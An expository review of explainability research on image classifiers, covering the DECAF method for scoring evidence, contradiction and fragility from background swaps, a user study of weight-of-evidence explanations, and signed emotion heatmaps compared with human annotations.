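Comparing a classifier's scores only with and without a patch can hide how the score changes in between. In the preprint *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) proposes a method that gradually reveals two versions of an input and tracks the difference between their scores. The versions differ in one respect, such as the background of a photograph. Both start from the same blurred image, so their scores are the same at first.

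Let r(t) be the difference at stage t, and let d be the final difference, when both versions are fully visible. The method first checks whether d is large enough to matter, using a threshold such as 0.02, and then sorts the size of each r(t) into one of three categories:

- If d reaches the threshold and r(t) has the same sign as d, the response counts as evidence.
- If d reaches the threshold and r(t) has the opposite sign, the response counts as contradiction.
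- If d is below the threshold, every response counts as fragility, whatever its sign.

The method then averages each category over the stages. The next table applies the rule to three invented cases, each with four equally weighted stages. The differences are between probabilities of the correct class, and the last number in each row is d.

| Differences at the four stages | Evidence | Contradiction | Fragility |
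|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0 |
| −0.10, 0.10, 0.20, −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0 |
| −0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.1025 |

The three categories always add up to the average size of the response. This average is 0.175 in the first two rows, so a method that reported only the size would give the same result for both.

DECAF counts a difference as evidence when it has the same sign as the final difference, whether that sign is positive or negative. Suppose the differences show how much the original background raises the probability compared with a new one. In the second row, the original background ends up lowering the probability by 0.30, which would usually make it counter-evidence. DECAF nevertheless records 0.10 of evidence: 0.025 from the first difference, which is also negative, and 0.075 from the final difference, which always counts as evidence. Exchanging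 the two versions of the image would leave all three numbers unchanged, so a user who wants to know whether the background supports the class has to look at the sign of d.

Contradiction detected reversals in a controlled test. Lei You trained 30 models on simple rendered scenes in which the colour of an object determined the class. Changing the colour of the wall left this rule intact, made the object's colour irrelevant, or reversed the rule. Contradiction correlated at 0.96 with how often the predictions swapped, while the size of the response correlated at about −0.04.

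### The ImageNet-9 audit

The main test on photographs used ImageNet-9, a collection with nine broad classes in which researchers can exchange the background while keeping the object. The whole audit covers 72 classifiers. For the comparison with actual behaviour, Lei You used 32 of them and 768 objects, and defined three kinds of behaviour without using the DECAF scores:

- For evidence, replacing a background typical of the correct class with a random one changes a correct prediction or lowers the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20.
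- For contradiction, changing the background makes the model switch to the class that the new background belongs to.
- For fragility, the final difference is below 0.02, but other disturbances, such as blur or noise, change the prediction or shift the probability by at least 0.20.

He then compared cases whose responses were within 5% of the same size but which behaved differently. The largest of the three DECAF scores matched an observed behaviour in 96.4% of these cases, compared with 35.0% for the size of the response alone.

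The 35.0% figure is a weak baseline. The size of a response is a single number that provides no basis for choosing among three categories, so it can do little better than guessing. DECAF's high figure is also partly due to the definitions, because the method records fragility only when the final difference is below 0.02, which the definition of fragile behaviour also requires.

Other results in the paper are more modest. One test measures how well each score ranks cases that show a behaviour above those that don't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among responses of similar size, DECAF averaged 0.677, compared with 0.517 for the size of the response. For the behaviour called evidence, DECAF's evidence score reached 0.930 and the final difference alone reached 0.960, which is unsurprising because the behaviour is itself a change between the two complete images. For fragility, DECAF reached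 0.878, while the size of the final difference reached only 0.316.

The results also depend on how the image is revealed. When the two versions emerged patch by patch instead of gradually sharpening as a whole, evidence hardly changed, but contradiction rose by a factor of about 1.8 and fragility by a factor of more than 4, even though the models and the complete images were the same. High fragility may therefore reflect a model's response to half-revealed images that it would never receive in use.

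### Whether two-sided evidence helps people

A correct account of the evidence helps little if people misread it. Tim Miller, whose survey of research on human explanation influenced Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, proposed in 2023 that decision aids should stop recommending an answer. In his approach, which he calls evaluative AI, a person chooses which options to consider, and the system supplies evidence for and against each. Testing whether this improves decisions requires comparing people who receive such evidence with people who receive something else, such as a recommendation.

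Alvarez-Melis and colleagues studied whether people could use weights of evidence at all. They interviewed ten machine learning practitioners as they used the method to examine a classifier that sorted news articles into six categories. The participants had rated their familiarity with weight of evidence at 0.9 on average, on a scale from 0 to 7, and first worked through a tutorial of about 40 minutes.

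Seven of the ten participants had trouble with the starting odds, and the group spent about a third of the tutorial on them. Most participants ended up ignoring or misusing them, although showing them separately was meant to prevent this. They still answered questions that depended on the odds, perhaps because the display also showed the resulting probabilities.

Participants generally understood the weights, but some confused a negative weight with a negative input value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. For example, an article's negative score for tone can have a positive weight for "world news" if negative language is typical of that category. Participants had no clear preference between weights for single inputs and weights for groups, and all switched between the two.

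The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people decide better with weights of evidence than without them. Its participants worked with machine learning professionally, and doctors or loan officers might find the weights harder to use.

In *IECLA*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how much each region of a photograph raises or lowers a classifier's score for an emotion. They compared these signed scores with the judgements of forty people, who marked which of 1,032 regions in 289 photographs supported or opposed the emotion.

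The model's signed scores had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the human judgements, compared with at most 0.12 for three other models trained on the same task. For the sign alone, the model scored 0.36 and its best competitor 0.18 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Guo and colleagues take this agreement to indicate that negative scores mark meaningful counter-evidence, but at 0.36 the model and the annotator still disagreed on many regions.

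Errors in the model may not explain all of this disagreement. Only one person judged each photograph, so the study didn't measure how often two people would have agreed. The model also learned to predict an emotion classifier's outputs. If a gloomy sky raises the classifier's score for "contentment", a faithful explanation has to report it as evidence for contentment, even though most people would disagree.

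In a separate part of the study, forty reviewers rated heatmaps from thirteen methods for accuracy and clarity, on a scale from −2 to 2. The signed heatmaps of Guo and colleagues had the highest average, 1.075, but most of the others averaged between 0.925 and 1.025, and the differences were not statistically significant. One method that averaged 1.025 shows only positive relevance, and its ranking of the regions correlated negatively with the human annotations. The ratings therefore did not reliably indicate whether a heatmap agreed with what people had marked in the photographs.
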